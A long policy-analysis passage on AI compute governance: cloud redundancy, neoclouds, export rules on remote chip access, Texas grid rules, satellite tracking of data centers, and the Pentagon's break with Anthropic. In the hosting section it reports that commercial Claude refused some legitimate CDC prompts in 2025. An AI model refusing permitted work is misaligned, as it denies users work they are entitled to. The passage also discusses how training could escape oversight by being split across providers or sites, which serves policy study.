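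The United States therefore has no general rule requiring cloud companies to identify the people who rent large amounts of AI compute. A narrower rule, in force since November 19, requires them to find out whether certain customers are Chinese-owned.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic added providers

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, when it first invested in the company. By 2024 OpenAI wanted more computing power than Microsoft could build for it, and that June the two companies brought in Oracle. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up exclusivity in return for the right to match any rival's offer of new capacity. In October 2025 it gave up that right too, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services.

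Anthropic never relied as heavily on a single cloud. It named Amazon its primary cloud provider in 2023 while continuing to use Google, and it added Microsoft in November 2025. The table lists the largest commitments that the companies announced, or that newspapers reported, between September 2025 and April 2026.

| Developer | Provider | Commitment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Oracle | About $300 billion over roughly five years, according to press reports |
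| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $38 billion over seven years, later raised by $100 billion over eight years |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion |
| Anthropic | Amazon | More than $100 billion over ten years |
| Anthropic | Google | Up to one million of Google's TPU chips |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | $30 billion |

These are promises spread over many years, and the developers still have to earn or raise most of the money. But they show how far OpenAI has moved since 2023, when it had one supplier. If its four contracts are treated as shares of one market, the concentration index is about 3,400, equivalent to 2.9 equal-sized suppliers.

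Both companies mainly gained capacity. They also gained bargaining power, because a provider that raises its prices can now lose the next contract. Anthropic gained a choice of hardware as well. It runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's chips, so a flaw in one design or a shortage of one product doesn't necessarily stop its work.

Running Claude on three kinds of chip gives engineers more places to look when something goes wrong. In August and September 2025, three faults made some of Claude's answers worse, and Anthropic took weeks to track them all down. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different kind of request, and at its worst it affected 16 percent of requests to one model. The other two arose on Google's chips, one from a wrong setting and one from a bug in the software that translates programs for them. Anthropic explained that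 each type of hardware needs its own adjustments. Using different chips did keep the two faults on Google's chips from affecting the other platforms.

Developers that use several clouds more often give each one separate jobs than split a training run across them, because the fast links a run needs are easiest to get inside one company's network. A second cloud is therefore a good backup for answering users but a poor one for a half-finished training run. The developer can save the run's progress, but few other companies will have enough suitable chips free to continue it.

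### What happened when clouds failed

Amazon's cloud had its worst failure in years on October 20, 2025. It began in northern Virginia with the system that keeps the internet address of a database service up to date. Amazon ran three copies of the program that applies the updates, so that the others could continue if one failed. Two of them interfered with each other and left the address blank, so customers could not reach the database for nearly three hours. Because many of Amazon's other services depend on the database, the company needed about fourteen and a half hours to restore everything.

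During the Amazon outage, Snapchat, the messaging app Signal and many other services went down. So did Perplexity, an AI search company, whose chief executive blamed Amazon. Claude kept working, and CNBC credited Anthropic's use of several clouds. This is the best direct evidence that using several cloud providers protects an AI service, but it is one case and depends on one news report. OpenAI's contract with Amazon came two weeks later, so the outage did not test it.

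Microsoft's cloud failed nine days after Amazon's. An accidental change to the settings of the system that directs incoming traffic disrupted service for more than eight hours. The two outages had unrelated causes, and a customer able to use either company's cloud could have kept working through both.

An outage of 14.5 hours is 0.17 percent of a year. If two clouds each lost that much time every year, independently of each other, both would be down together for about a minute and a half a year. Any shared cause of failure would matter far more than this chance overlap, and one appeared within a month.

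Many websites route their traffic through Cloudflare, a company that filters out attacks. On November 18, 2025, a file that Cloudflare uses to detect automated traffic grew too large for its software to load, and the software crashed. The main disruption lasted about three hours. Many users could not reach ChatGPT or Claude, although the two competing developers rent from several clouds and their computing power was intact. Five months earlier, Cloudflare had lost services when Google's cloud went down, because it stored some of its data there.

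War can also disable data centers that were placed apart to keep them from failing together. Amazon divides each region into zones, groups of data centers far enough apart, and with separate enough power, that a fire or flood should stop only one zone. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon said that two of its three zones in the Emirates were badly impaired, and it urged customers to move their work to other regions. A second cloud company with data centers in the same city would have been a weak backup, since the same drones could have reached it.

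The hyperscalers' ordinary failures are therefore independent, since they come from each company's own software errors. The hyperscalers fail together because of problems at the companies between them and their users, in the places where they build near one another, or at the chip factory they all depend on.

### Neoclouds

Neoclouds, which mainly rent out AI chips, grew because the hyperscalers could not build fast enough. The market tracker Synergy Research Group put their combined revenue above $5 billion in the second quarter of 2025, roughly three times as much as a year earlier. That was about 5 percent of cloud infrastructure spending that quarter. Their share of AI compute is certainly higher, because hyperscalers earn much of their revenue from storage, databases and ordinary servers.

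When CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, went public in March 2025, it disclosed that all of its AI chips came from Nvidia. Microsoft provided 62 percent of its 2024 revenue, and its two largest customers together provided 77 percent. It owed about $8 billion, much of it borrowed against the chips.

CoreWeave's borrowing has grown since. In the third quarter of 2025 it earned $52 million from its operations and paid $311 million in interest. It can keep going as long as lenders trust that customers will honor its signed contracts, which are worth far more than its current sales. That trust depends on a few customers, and OpenAI, one of the largest, also has to raise the money it has promised to pay.

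Nvidia supplies CoreWeave and owns shares in it. In September 2025 it also agreed to buy any capacity that CoreWeave could not sell, through April 2032, in a deal initially worth $6.3 billion. The arrangement makes CoreWeave safer for its lenders as long as Nvidia prospers. If demand for Nvidia's chips collapsed, CoreWeave would lose customers, the value of its collateral and its buyer of last resort all at once.

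Neoclouds also overlap with the hyperscalers. Microsoft rents capacity from CoreWeave and has signed a contract worth at least $17.4 billion with Nebius, a neocloud based in the Netherlands. A developer that buys from both Microsoft and CoreWeave could have both suppliers running its work in the same building. Neoclouds often rent their data centers from other companies. In November 2025, CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast because another company was late finishing a data center for it.

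A neocloud is a useful backup against a software error at a hyperscaler because it runs its own systems. It offers much less protection against a shortage of Nvidia chips or a fall in AI spending. CoreWeave is a poor backup against trouble at Microsoft, which provides most of CoreWeave's revenue.

Unlike a power cut, though, a financial failure would leave the chips usable, and creditors would have good reason to keep renting them out. Customers might face new terms or a new owner before a shutdown.

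### One developer, several records

When a developer uses several clouds, no provider has the whole record of its work, even if the developer isn't trying to hide anything, and only the developer can add up the total. For example, a developer might spend 6 × 10^24 operations on the main training of a model at one cloud, 3 × 10^24 on making synthetic data at another and 2 × 10^24 on fine-tuning at a third. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold, but each provider's figure is well below it.

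A single training run can also span several sites. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two forms of this, which policy writers often confuse. In what they call distributed training, one organization coordinates a run across data centers that are far apart. In decentralized training, many contributors lend their chips over the internet and nobody is in charge.

Developers distribute training across several sites mostly because it is hard to find enough electricity in one place. The largest runs drew well over 100 megawatts by 2025, and Kryś and colleagues cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. A developer can put a copy of the model at each site, train each copy on different data and combine the results at intervals. Newer methods reduce the communication between copies, often by a factor of as much as 500. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, and Google did the same with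 Gemini 1.5.

Distributed training changes little for an overseer when one company owns all the sites, because that company still has the full record and can stop the run. Oversight is harder when the sites belong to different companies, because each has a record of only its own part. Kryś and colleagues conclude that providers would find it hard to detect a run split this way unless they shared information. They are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

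Decentralized training raises a harder problem, because there may be no company to send an order to. By mid-2025 startups had raised about $145 million for it and trained models of around 10 billion parameters using chips on different continents. Those models did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size. The startups' published goal is a network with no central coordinator, in which the training run would reorganize itself whenever a participant dropped out.

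For now, the largest training runs are likely to stay with the companies that have the most chips. The newer methods reduce communication but not the amount of arithmetic, and hyperscalers can adopt any that work. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to remain relevant because developers still have to obtain the compute.

### Foreign customers who rent controlled chips

For years, a Chinese company that could not legally buy an Nvidia chip could rent one in Malaysia or Virginia and use it remotely. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

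The Remote Access Security Act would change the statute to let Commerce control remote use of a restricted chip as it controls shipments. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. It is not among the three chip bills that congressional leaders plan to attach to this year's defense bill.

BIS's November rule covers much of the same ground by controlling chip exports. An exporter needs a license to send restricted chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows that the site will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered, or with a parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The license requirement also applies if a data center takes on such customers later, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A data center that already had such customers when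 the rule came out has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses to classify chips. An H200 has about 15,800 units and a B300 about 54,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s or 220 B300s. At 30 percent efficiency, 760 H200s would need about 17 months to reach 10^25 operations. The rule therefore covers customers far smaller than a frontier developer, which makes it harder to keep large jobs below the threshold. Data centers that share work as a single system count together, as Morrison Foerster notes, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading that system across many small buildings. Unconnected data centers are counted separately, and nobody is responsible for adding up what one customer rents from all of them.

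Parts of the rule will be hard to apply. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Those systems can run on the same chips as a language model, so a data center that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is doing, which is what cloud companies know least about. The license requirement also depends on the exporter's "knowledge", which gives careless companies a reason to avoid finding out, though it encourages careful ones to ask questions. BIS does require companies to check who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

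The rule is less legally secure than a statute would be. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about earlier rentals to Chinese companies contestable, and the public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027. The rule is also unusual because, according to BIS, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

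Experts disagree about whether restricting rentals is wise. Heim and Egan's comparison suggests that renting advanced chips to foreign customers is easier to govern than selling them. A provider can see how much a customer uses and can end the service at any time, which nobody can do with a chip that is already in China. They proposed a scheme for checking customers. On this view, a ban on rentals gives up a way to monitor Chinese developers and sends them to Huawei.

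Supporters of the ban can reply that closing a customer's account does not recover a model the customer has already trained. A provider can stop a training run halfway, but once the run has finished the customer can copy the weights and leave. This argument is strongest for training and weaker for a company that rents chips to serve its users, because that company needs the chips every day and a cutoff would disrupt it immediately. The November rule treats both uses alike and leaves BIS to distinguish them case by case when it reviews applications.

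### Which rules the providers share

The largest hyperscalers are all American, so the US government and American courts can give orders to all of them. But few rules on AI apply to them all. The export rules do, but they concern only certain foreign customers. No common rule requires the companies to identify large domestic customers or report big training runs, and each company writes its own terms of service. A developer that one of them turned away for reckless work could legally take the same work to another.

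Neoclouds are based in a wider range of countries. CoreWeave is American, Nebius has its headquarters in the Netherlands, and other chip-rental companies have grown up in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect one of these, Megaspeed of Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips, according to Stan. The export rules still constrain neoclouds because they can't expand without restricted chips. A neocloud that ignored Washington would keep its existing machines but could lose access to the next generation. Neoclouds are governable because they depend on Nvidia, which also makes them poor backups for one another.

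The November rule will also affect who the new suppliers are. In Singapore and the four other countries it singles out, American-owned buyers need no license as long as the exporter files regular reports. A local neocloud in Singapore therefore has to wait for a license that an American competitor there doesn't need. Over time, the exemption should lead to American companies owning more of the region's AI data centers, which would make those data centers easier for American officials to oversee. Singaporean customers would have fewer suppliers to choose from if they wanted one that Washington could not order to cut them off.

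## Electric power and data centers that developers build themselves

A developer can build its own data center to avoid relying on a cloud company that could close its account. It still needs land, chips and a very large supply of electricity, and the electricity often takes longest to arrange. The largest AI data centers use as much power as small cities and go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. New power lines and substations can take longer.

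Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including $26 billion for servers and networking. If servers stay useful for five years, every month that a gigawatt of them sits without power wastes more than $400 million. Developers will therefore accept a good deal of outside control in return for an earlier grid connection, and many now build their own power plants.

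### What a grid connection lets others do

The pressure on the grid is clearest in Texas. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs a separate grid for most of the state, overseen by the state's Public Utility Commission. In June 2026 ERCOT was tracking requests from large users for more than 438 gigawatts, nearly 90 percent of it for data centers, according to Utility Dive. By August the total was 474 gigawatts, several times the state's record demand. ERCOT expects that some of these projects will never be built.

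A grid operator can delay a site, set terms for it and cut its power. ERCOT now studies projects of 75 megawatts or more in batches, and in June it expected to publish the transmission plan for the first batch in the fall of 2027. A developer that applied in mid-2026 would therefore wait more than a year for the plan, and longer for any new lines to be built.

In July 2026 the Texas Public Utility Commission approved "ride-through" rules for data centers (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*). Ride-through means staying connected during a brief disturbance in voltage or frequency. If many data centers switched to their own generators at the same moment, the sudden drop in demand could unbalance the grid. ERCOT can have a risky load disconnected, though the industry disputes the commission's authority over customers.

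Terms for grid access can also include disclosure. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in ERCOT's queue, covering each project's water use, power supply, public subsidies and controlling owners. Some data centers had ignored an earlier survey of their water and power use. Patel's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) reports that this time the state could deny grid access to projects that failed to answer. The law firm White & Case, in *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, reads the governor's letter as a request for information that changes no policy. But ERCOT postponed the next phase of its first batch until the audit was complete. Patel's *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (2026) reports that the research firm BNEF estimated the pause could delay 49.8 gigawatts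 of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion.

The pressure has since eased. In September the commission adopted softer connection standards than it had proposed in March, dropping a non-refundable fee and extending deadlines (DiGangi, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, 2026). By November 18 state environmental regulators were reviewing data center permits again (Rains, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, 2026). ERCOT aimed to finish its audit by December (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, 2026).

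### Cutting off large loads in an emergency

When a grid runs short of power, its operator may order utilities to disconnect customers to keep the whole system from collapsing, which is called firm load shed. A Texas law of June 2025, Senate Bill 6 (SB 6), puts data centers among the customers that must be ready for it. For large loads connected after 2025, the Texas Utilities Code's *Large Load Demand Management Service* (2025) requires each utility to plan how it will reduce the customer's load and to install any necessary equipment before connecting that customer. A separate, voluntary program pays users of 75 megawatts or more to reduce their demand or switch to backup generation earlier in a shortage, Utility Dive reported when Governor Abbott signed the bill.

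The commission imposes tougher terms on a data center that sits beside an existing power plant and uses its output directly. The data center must be able to shut off completely within 30 minutes of an ERCOT emergency instruction, receives no compensation for doing so, and can't join the paid programs for reducing demand.

The first test concerned a 265.5-megawatt wind farm in the Texas Panhandle. The data center company Crusoe planned two data centers behind the wind farm's single grid connection, one of 265 megawatts and one of 260, the second in partnership with Google. ERCOT wanted both data centers to shut down in an emergency, which made the combined obligation 525.5 megawatts. The companies called this double-counting because the wind farm could return at most 265.5 megawatts to the grid.

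On July 24, 2026, the commission sided with ERCOT. If one data center shut down and the other kept running, the second would use the wind power and the grid would gain nothing. ERCOT also feared that developers would pair huge data centers with very small generators to shield most of their load from shutdowns. Crusoe objected that sudden shutdowns damage servers and can lose data, but the commission treated that as a risk the company had accepted in exchange for a faster connection. The conditions also bind future owners, and the companies must apply for a review after three to five years.

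### Federal decisions on large loads

Elsewhere in the country, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary directed it to consider rules for connecting large loads, which FERC describes as generally those above 20 megawatts.

FERC's first major decision on the subject, in December 2025, concerned PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic. A large data center there that wanted full service would probably have had to wait for every necessary network upgrade. FERC required PJM to offer data centers beside power plants new kinds of service, including one that PJM can interrupt, so that they can start sooner, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. ERCOT's batch process has a similar arrangement for customers who let it reduce their power when local lines are full.

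On June 18, 2026, FERC ruled on requests to reconsider the PJM order and opened proceedings against the regional grid operators, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). FERC named five areas of reform and gave the six operators until August 17 to respond, the law firm Linklaters explains. The orders describe what FERC expects, though the law firm Willkie (2026) notes that they set no single national tariff.

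There is therefore no common rule for power across the country. A utility is usually a monopoly in its area, so a developer that dislikes its terms has to dispute them or build elsewhere. Utility Dive reported that in August 2026 Microsoft was disputing a service agreement in Wisconsin, and another developer accused the utility ComEd of using monopoly power to block a data center in Illinois. Moving requires finding another site and joining another queue for power, so it protects a project that is still being planned much better than one already under construction.

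### Power plants beside the data center

Developers can avoid some of the wait by generating electricity on site. The wider campus around the Texas wind farm has 933 megawatts of off-grid gas turbines under construction. They would supply about six buildings the size of those at OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, which Epoch AI estimates at 147 megawatts each. In June 2026, Microsoft announced a 2-gigawatt data center in Pecos, Texas, and said it would pay for all of the energy infrastructure.

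A site with no grid connection generally falls outside ERCOT's process, though it may still have to register with the commission. Epoch AI finds that sites that start on their own power almost always connect to the grid eventually.

A developer that builds its own power plant needs spare turbines. Suppose a data center needs ten turbines and each is out of service 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. With exactly ten, the site has full power only 60 percent of the time. With twelve, it has full power 98 percent of the time, and with fourteen it falls short for about four hours a year. But the spare turbines are useless if the gas stops, because every turbine on the site probably draws on the same pipeline. Texas had a shared failure of this kind in the winter storm of February 2021, when gas wells froze as power plants were failing.

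### xAI's turbines near Memphis

The best-documented case of a developer generating its own power is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. The power plant for Colossus 2, its Memphis data center behind the chatbot Grok, is across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. According to a complaint by the civil rights organization NAACP (2026), xAI and a subsidiary installed and began operating 27 gas turbines there between August and December 2025 without an air permit.

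Mississippi officials had told xAI in a letter that its turbines needed no permit because they were "temporary" and "mobile", as Rozier reports in *NAACP sues xAI over data center turbines in Southaven*. The NAACP's lawyers answer that the federal Clean Air Act contains no such exemption. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly ruled that turbines like these need permits before they run. Nearly two weeks after that ruling, a thermal camera on a drone filmed some of xAI's turbines running, according to Earthjustice, a legal group representing the NAACP.

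Mississippi then issued a permit for 41 turbines. Opponents appealed the permit on April 9, 2026, arguing that it violates the law and threatens residents' health (Southern Environmental Law Center, *Groups appeal air permit for xAI’s personal power plant in North Mississippi*, 2026). Five days later the NAACP sued over the turbines that were already running. In May its lawyers asked the court to order xAI to stop running them until it had proper permits, the Mississippi Free Press reported.

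The suit seeks penalties of up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). If the court counted one violation a day, the penalty would be less than $4 million a month, about a hundredth of the monthly cost of leaving a gigawatt of servers idle. A developer in a hurry might simply pay it, so a court order to switch off the turbines would matter far more.

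The Clean Air Act applies in both Tennessee and Mississippi, but its effect here depended on the state agency that applied it first, and Mississippi's agency was willing to let the turbines run. The federal ruling and the lawsuit came after xAI had its power.

### Which outsiders drop out and which remain

A developer that owns its site has no landlord to evict it, and no cloud company holds billing records of its training runs. If it also generates its own power, it can start operating before the utility is ready to supply it, and can avoid the utility's terms for as long as it stays off the grid.

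The table compares the outsiders that still matter for such a site with and without a grid connection.

| Outsider | Site on the grid | Site on its own gas plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utility and grid operator | Can delay it, set terms and cut its power | Little influence until the site asks to connect |
| Air regulator | Permits the backup generators | Permits a whole power plant |
| Gas supplier and pipeline | No direct role | Can stop the site by stopping the gas |
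| Local government or voters | Can refuse the building | Can refuse the building and the plant |
| Chip seller | Can refuse or delay chips | The same |
| Outside observers | Can see the cooling equipment, generators and substation | Can also see the turbines |

A developer that builds its own power plant and data center has fewer suppliers that could stop it on any given day. Most of the outside parties that remain have the most influence before the site opens. For example, an inspector can reject an air permit application. Once the plant has its permit and the chips have arrived, the gas supplier is the main outsider that could stop the site quickly, and it knows no more than an electric utility would about what the chips are computing.

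### Finding large sites from outside

Outsiders can identify data centers even when developers build them privately. Epoch AI finds large AI data centers through news reports, company statements, permits and satellite images. Its analysts look for rows of cooling units with fans, lines of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. A factory might have any one of these, but together they usually indicate a data center.

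The analysts then estimate power from cooling, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat. They multiply the number of cooling units by the capacity of each, inferred from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. They divide the total by an allowance for heat from lights and power supplies to estimate the power of the computing equipment. At one Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

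In theory, the estimate of cooling capacity can be wrong by a factor of two. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 percent of the time. Figures from six sources on the Abilene site ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, an impossible figure for the building.

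These errors hardly affect the first question a regulator would ask, which is whether a site could train a very large model. A 100-megawatt site could hold roughly 80,000 H100s, about as much computing power as Huawei's Horinger site, and perform 10^25 operations in about five days. If the power estimate were off by a factor of 1.4, this would take between three and a half and seven days.

Missing sites are a bigger problem. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Coverage is best in the United States and for the largest sites, but the many data centers below 100 megawatts could together provide a lot of computing. Some buildings show no obvious cooling equipment from above, including a standard Amazon design that can house tens of thousands of chips. The Federation of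 American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that Epoch AI publishes its general method but not detailed instructions for reading the images, while SemiAnalysis sells its own tracking data to companies.

Epoch AI often can't tell who is using the chips in a data center, because developers and cloud companies keep their rental agreements secret. This is easier to determine for a self-built site, since its owner is also its main user. On-site gas power can also help, because applications for air permits often include the owner's name, blueprints and the number of planned buildings. xAI ran its turbines without a permit, but they were still found with a drone.

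### Local votes

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). All but one went against data centers, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five Ohio communities, including Granville and Urbana, banned data centers outright, and four banned those using more than 25 megawatts. A Wisconsin community now requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. By Epoch AI's estimates, that amount would cover only the construction of a site with about 38 megawatts of computing equipment.

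Voters who rejected data center projects were angry about utility costs and pollution, according to Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. The limits they set make little sense as AI safety rules, because a 25-megawatt site can still perform 10^25 operations in about three weeks.

A town's refusal, like a single cloud company's, leaves the developer free to look elsewhere, for example in the next county. Ballot measures also tend to appear where opponents are already organized, so the opponents' 40 wins in 41 votes are weak evidence about places that held no vote. A state-wide rule would be much harder to avoid. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Texas Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called on Abbott to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions.

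### Could a power cut serve AI oversight?

The equipment to cut off power to a Texas data center might already be in place, but SB 6 provides for its use when the grid is short of power. A regulator who learned that a developer was training a dangerous model there could not rely on that provision if there were no shortage. Utilities must generally serve customers without undue discrimination, so a utility that cut off a data center because of the model being trained there would expect a lawsuit. Lawmakers would have to authorize shutoffs for this purpose.

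Cutting the power is also imprecise. In a hyperscaler's building, it would stop online shops and hospital records along with the training run. At a site that a single developer built for its own models, it would disrupt fewer other services, and there is no cloud company that could stop the training run more selectively. The computing might continue anyway, because data centers keep backup generators, often large enough to run the whole site, although Epoch AI notes that the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup than that. A developer can also copy a trained model to another data center in the time it takes to transfer a file.

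Regular use would weaken this lever. White & Case suggests that the 30-minute shutdown rule could already encourage developers to build long-lasting batteries or off-grid power systems. Developers who feared politically motivated shutdowns would have a stronger motive to leave the grid, much as satellite makers advertised products free of American parts.

Requiring disclosure is a better use of the grid's leverage. Texas has shown that a state can make disclosure a condition of connection for hundreds of gigawatts of projects at once. Its audit records who owns each project, but that isn't enough to identify a data center's users. In March 2026 Crusoe transferred the second data center at the wind farm to a separate company, Ensign Infrastructure, and the paperwork now names Ensign although the project's partner is Google. If the connection form also required developers to say who would use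 the chips, and off-grid sites had to complete it when they registered with the state, it would provide the information that satellite images most often lack.

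## Model hosting: one provider, several clouds or open weights

Hosting is the layer of the AI supply chain that most users deal with directly. They send requests to a model that someone else runs, and the host may be able to read a request, refuse it or swap in a different model. Because weights are easy to copy, redundancy at this layer depends mainly on who is allowed to hold them.

The developer of a closed model can choose to sell it only through its own service, or let several cloud companies sell it too, as Anthropic does with Claude. If a model's weights are open, anyone with the hardware can host it.

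### Who controls a hosted model

The table shows the typical division of control. Contracts vary, especially when a cloud company sells someone else's model.

| | Only through the developer | Closed model on several clouds | Open weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can see how people use it | The developer | The cloud company, and the developer if its contracts allow | Whoever runs that copy |
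| Who can change the model | The developer | The developer, by supplying a new version | Anyone who has a copy |
| Who can cut off a user | The developer | The cloud company, or the developer acting through it | Each host, but the user can go elsewhere or run a copy |
| Who can withdraw the model | The developer | The developer, with each cloud's cooperation | Nobody, though each host can delete its own copy |
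| What could stop every user at once | A failure or decision at the developer | A decision by the developer, or a government order against it | A shortage of suitable chips |

Selling a model through several clouds protects customers when one cloud breaks down, but not from decisions by the model's developer. For example, a customer who buys Claude from both Amazon and Google still depends on Anthropic.

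A developer also loses control as copies of its model move further from its own servers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how this happens with Claude. In the commercial version, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Once a partner company has installed Claude Gov on a military network, Anthropic can't read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change how the model behaves, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Defense Department test before anyone uses it.

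Anthropic's usage policy still applied to its military customers, but only as a contract. A developer therefore has almost as little control over a closed model installed on a customer's isolated network as over an open one. The main difference is that the developer knows who has the copy and can decline to supply the next version.

### Switching between closed models

Switching between closed models is easier than switching cloud companies, and far easier than switching chip factories. Models from rival developers all accept and return ordinary text. A simple chatbot that already uses a service such as OpenRouter may need only a few settings changed. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, the defense software company that hosted Claude on military networks, says that installing a new model is simple.

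Switching models is difficult because of everything people have built around the old one. Developers adjust their prompts until one model gives reliable answers, and the same wording may work worse with another. They also have to retest the model's connections to databases and other programs. If they have fine-tuned a closed model on their own examples, they usually have to repeat that work for the new model. Models also differ in which requests they refuse. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic and its partners had to fix the problem.

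Users also have to unlearn habits when they switch models. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that users learn a model's typical mistakes by trial and error. After a switch, they may keep checking for the old model's mistakes and miss the new one's.

Security approval adds more delay on classified networks. Anthropic needed 18 months of vetting to get its Top Secret clearance, according to the court's order. Several companies sold models comparable to Claude in early 2026, but few could have put one on a classified network within a week.

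### The Pentagon's dependence on Claude

In 2026, the Defense Department found out how much these hosting choices matter. Claude had been the first frontier model on classified government networks, through Palantir and Amazon (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). In the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which covered mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI.

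After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Anthropic's model. Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, took it as a warning. According to Fortune (2026), Michael recalled wondering what would happen if the software went down or refused a request during the next fight, and telling Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the Pentagon might have no alternative.

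On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Defense Department and others. Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply-chain risk", a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Agencies that used Claude as a separate tool dropped it almost immediately. The government's personnel office blocked access the same day, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The military took much longer. Jeans and Stone of Reuters reported in March that Palantir's Maven, a system for analyzing intelligence and choosing targets, relied on prompts and workflows built with Claude. Two weeks later the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start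 the transition, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Meanwhile the military kept using Claude in its campaign against Iran, according to Washington Post reporting summarized by McNamee.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael said on September 10 that the transition was about 90 percent complete and that he expected to finish by the end of the month. The department's 180-day deadline had passed on September 1. Maven had switched months earlier, and Michael said its users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he also conceded that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of any dispute.

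A second approved model would have saved the Pentagon most of those seven months. The circumstances were still favorable, because the Pentagon chose to leave and Anthropic had offered to help with the move. If Anthropic had gone bankrupt, the installed copies would have kept running. A fault in Claude itself, such as a weakness an enemy could exploit, would have been much worse, because the Pentagon had no other model on those networks.

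The replacements also fell short of Claude in some areas. In April, while the designation was still in effect, senior White House officials discussed with Anthropic how the government could use Mythos, Anthropic's new model with strong cybersecurity skills. According to news reports cited in the court's order, the National Security Agency was already deploying it. Rival models could take over summarizing intelligence, but the government evidently did not think they could replace Mythos.

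### When a supplier sets the limits

Anthropic was trying to govern how its customer used AI, and its refusal could work only if the other suppliers refused too. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the designation. It first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then added limits on surveillance after a public backlash, according to Scientific American. Public pressure brought the two companies' positions closer together, but no law requires either company to keep its limits.

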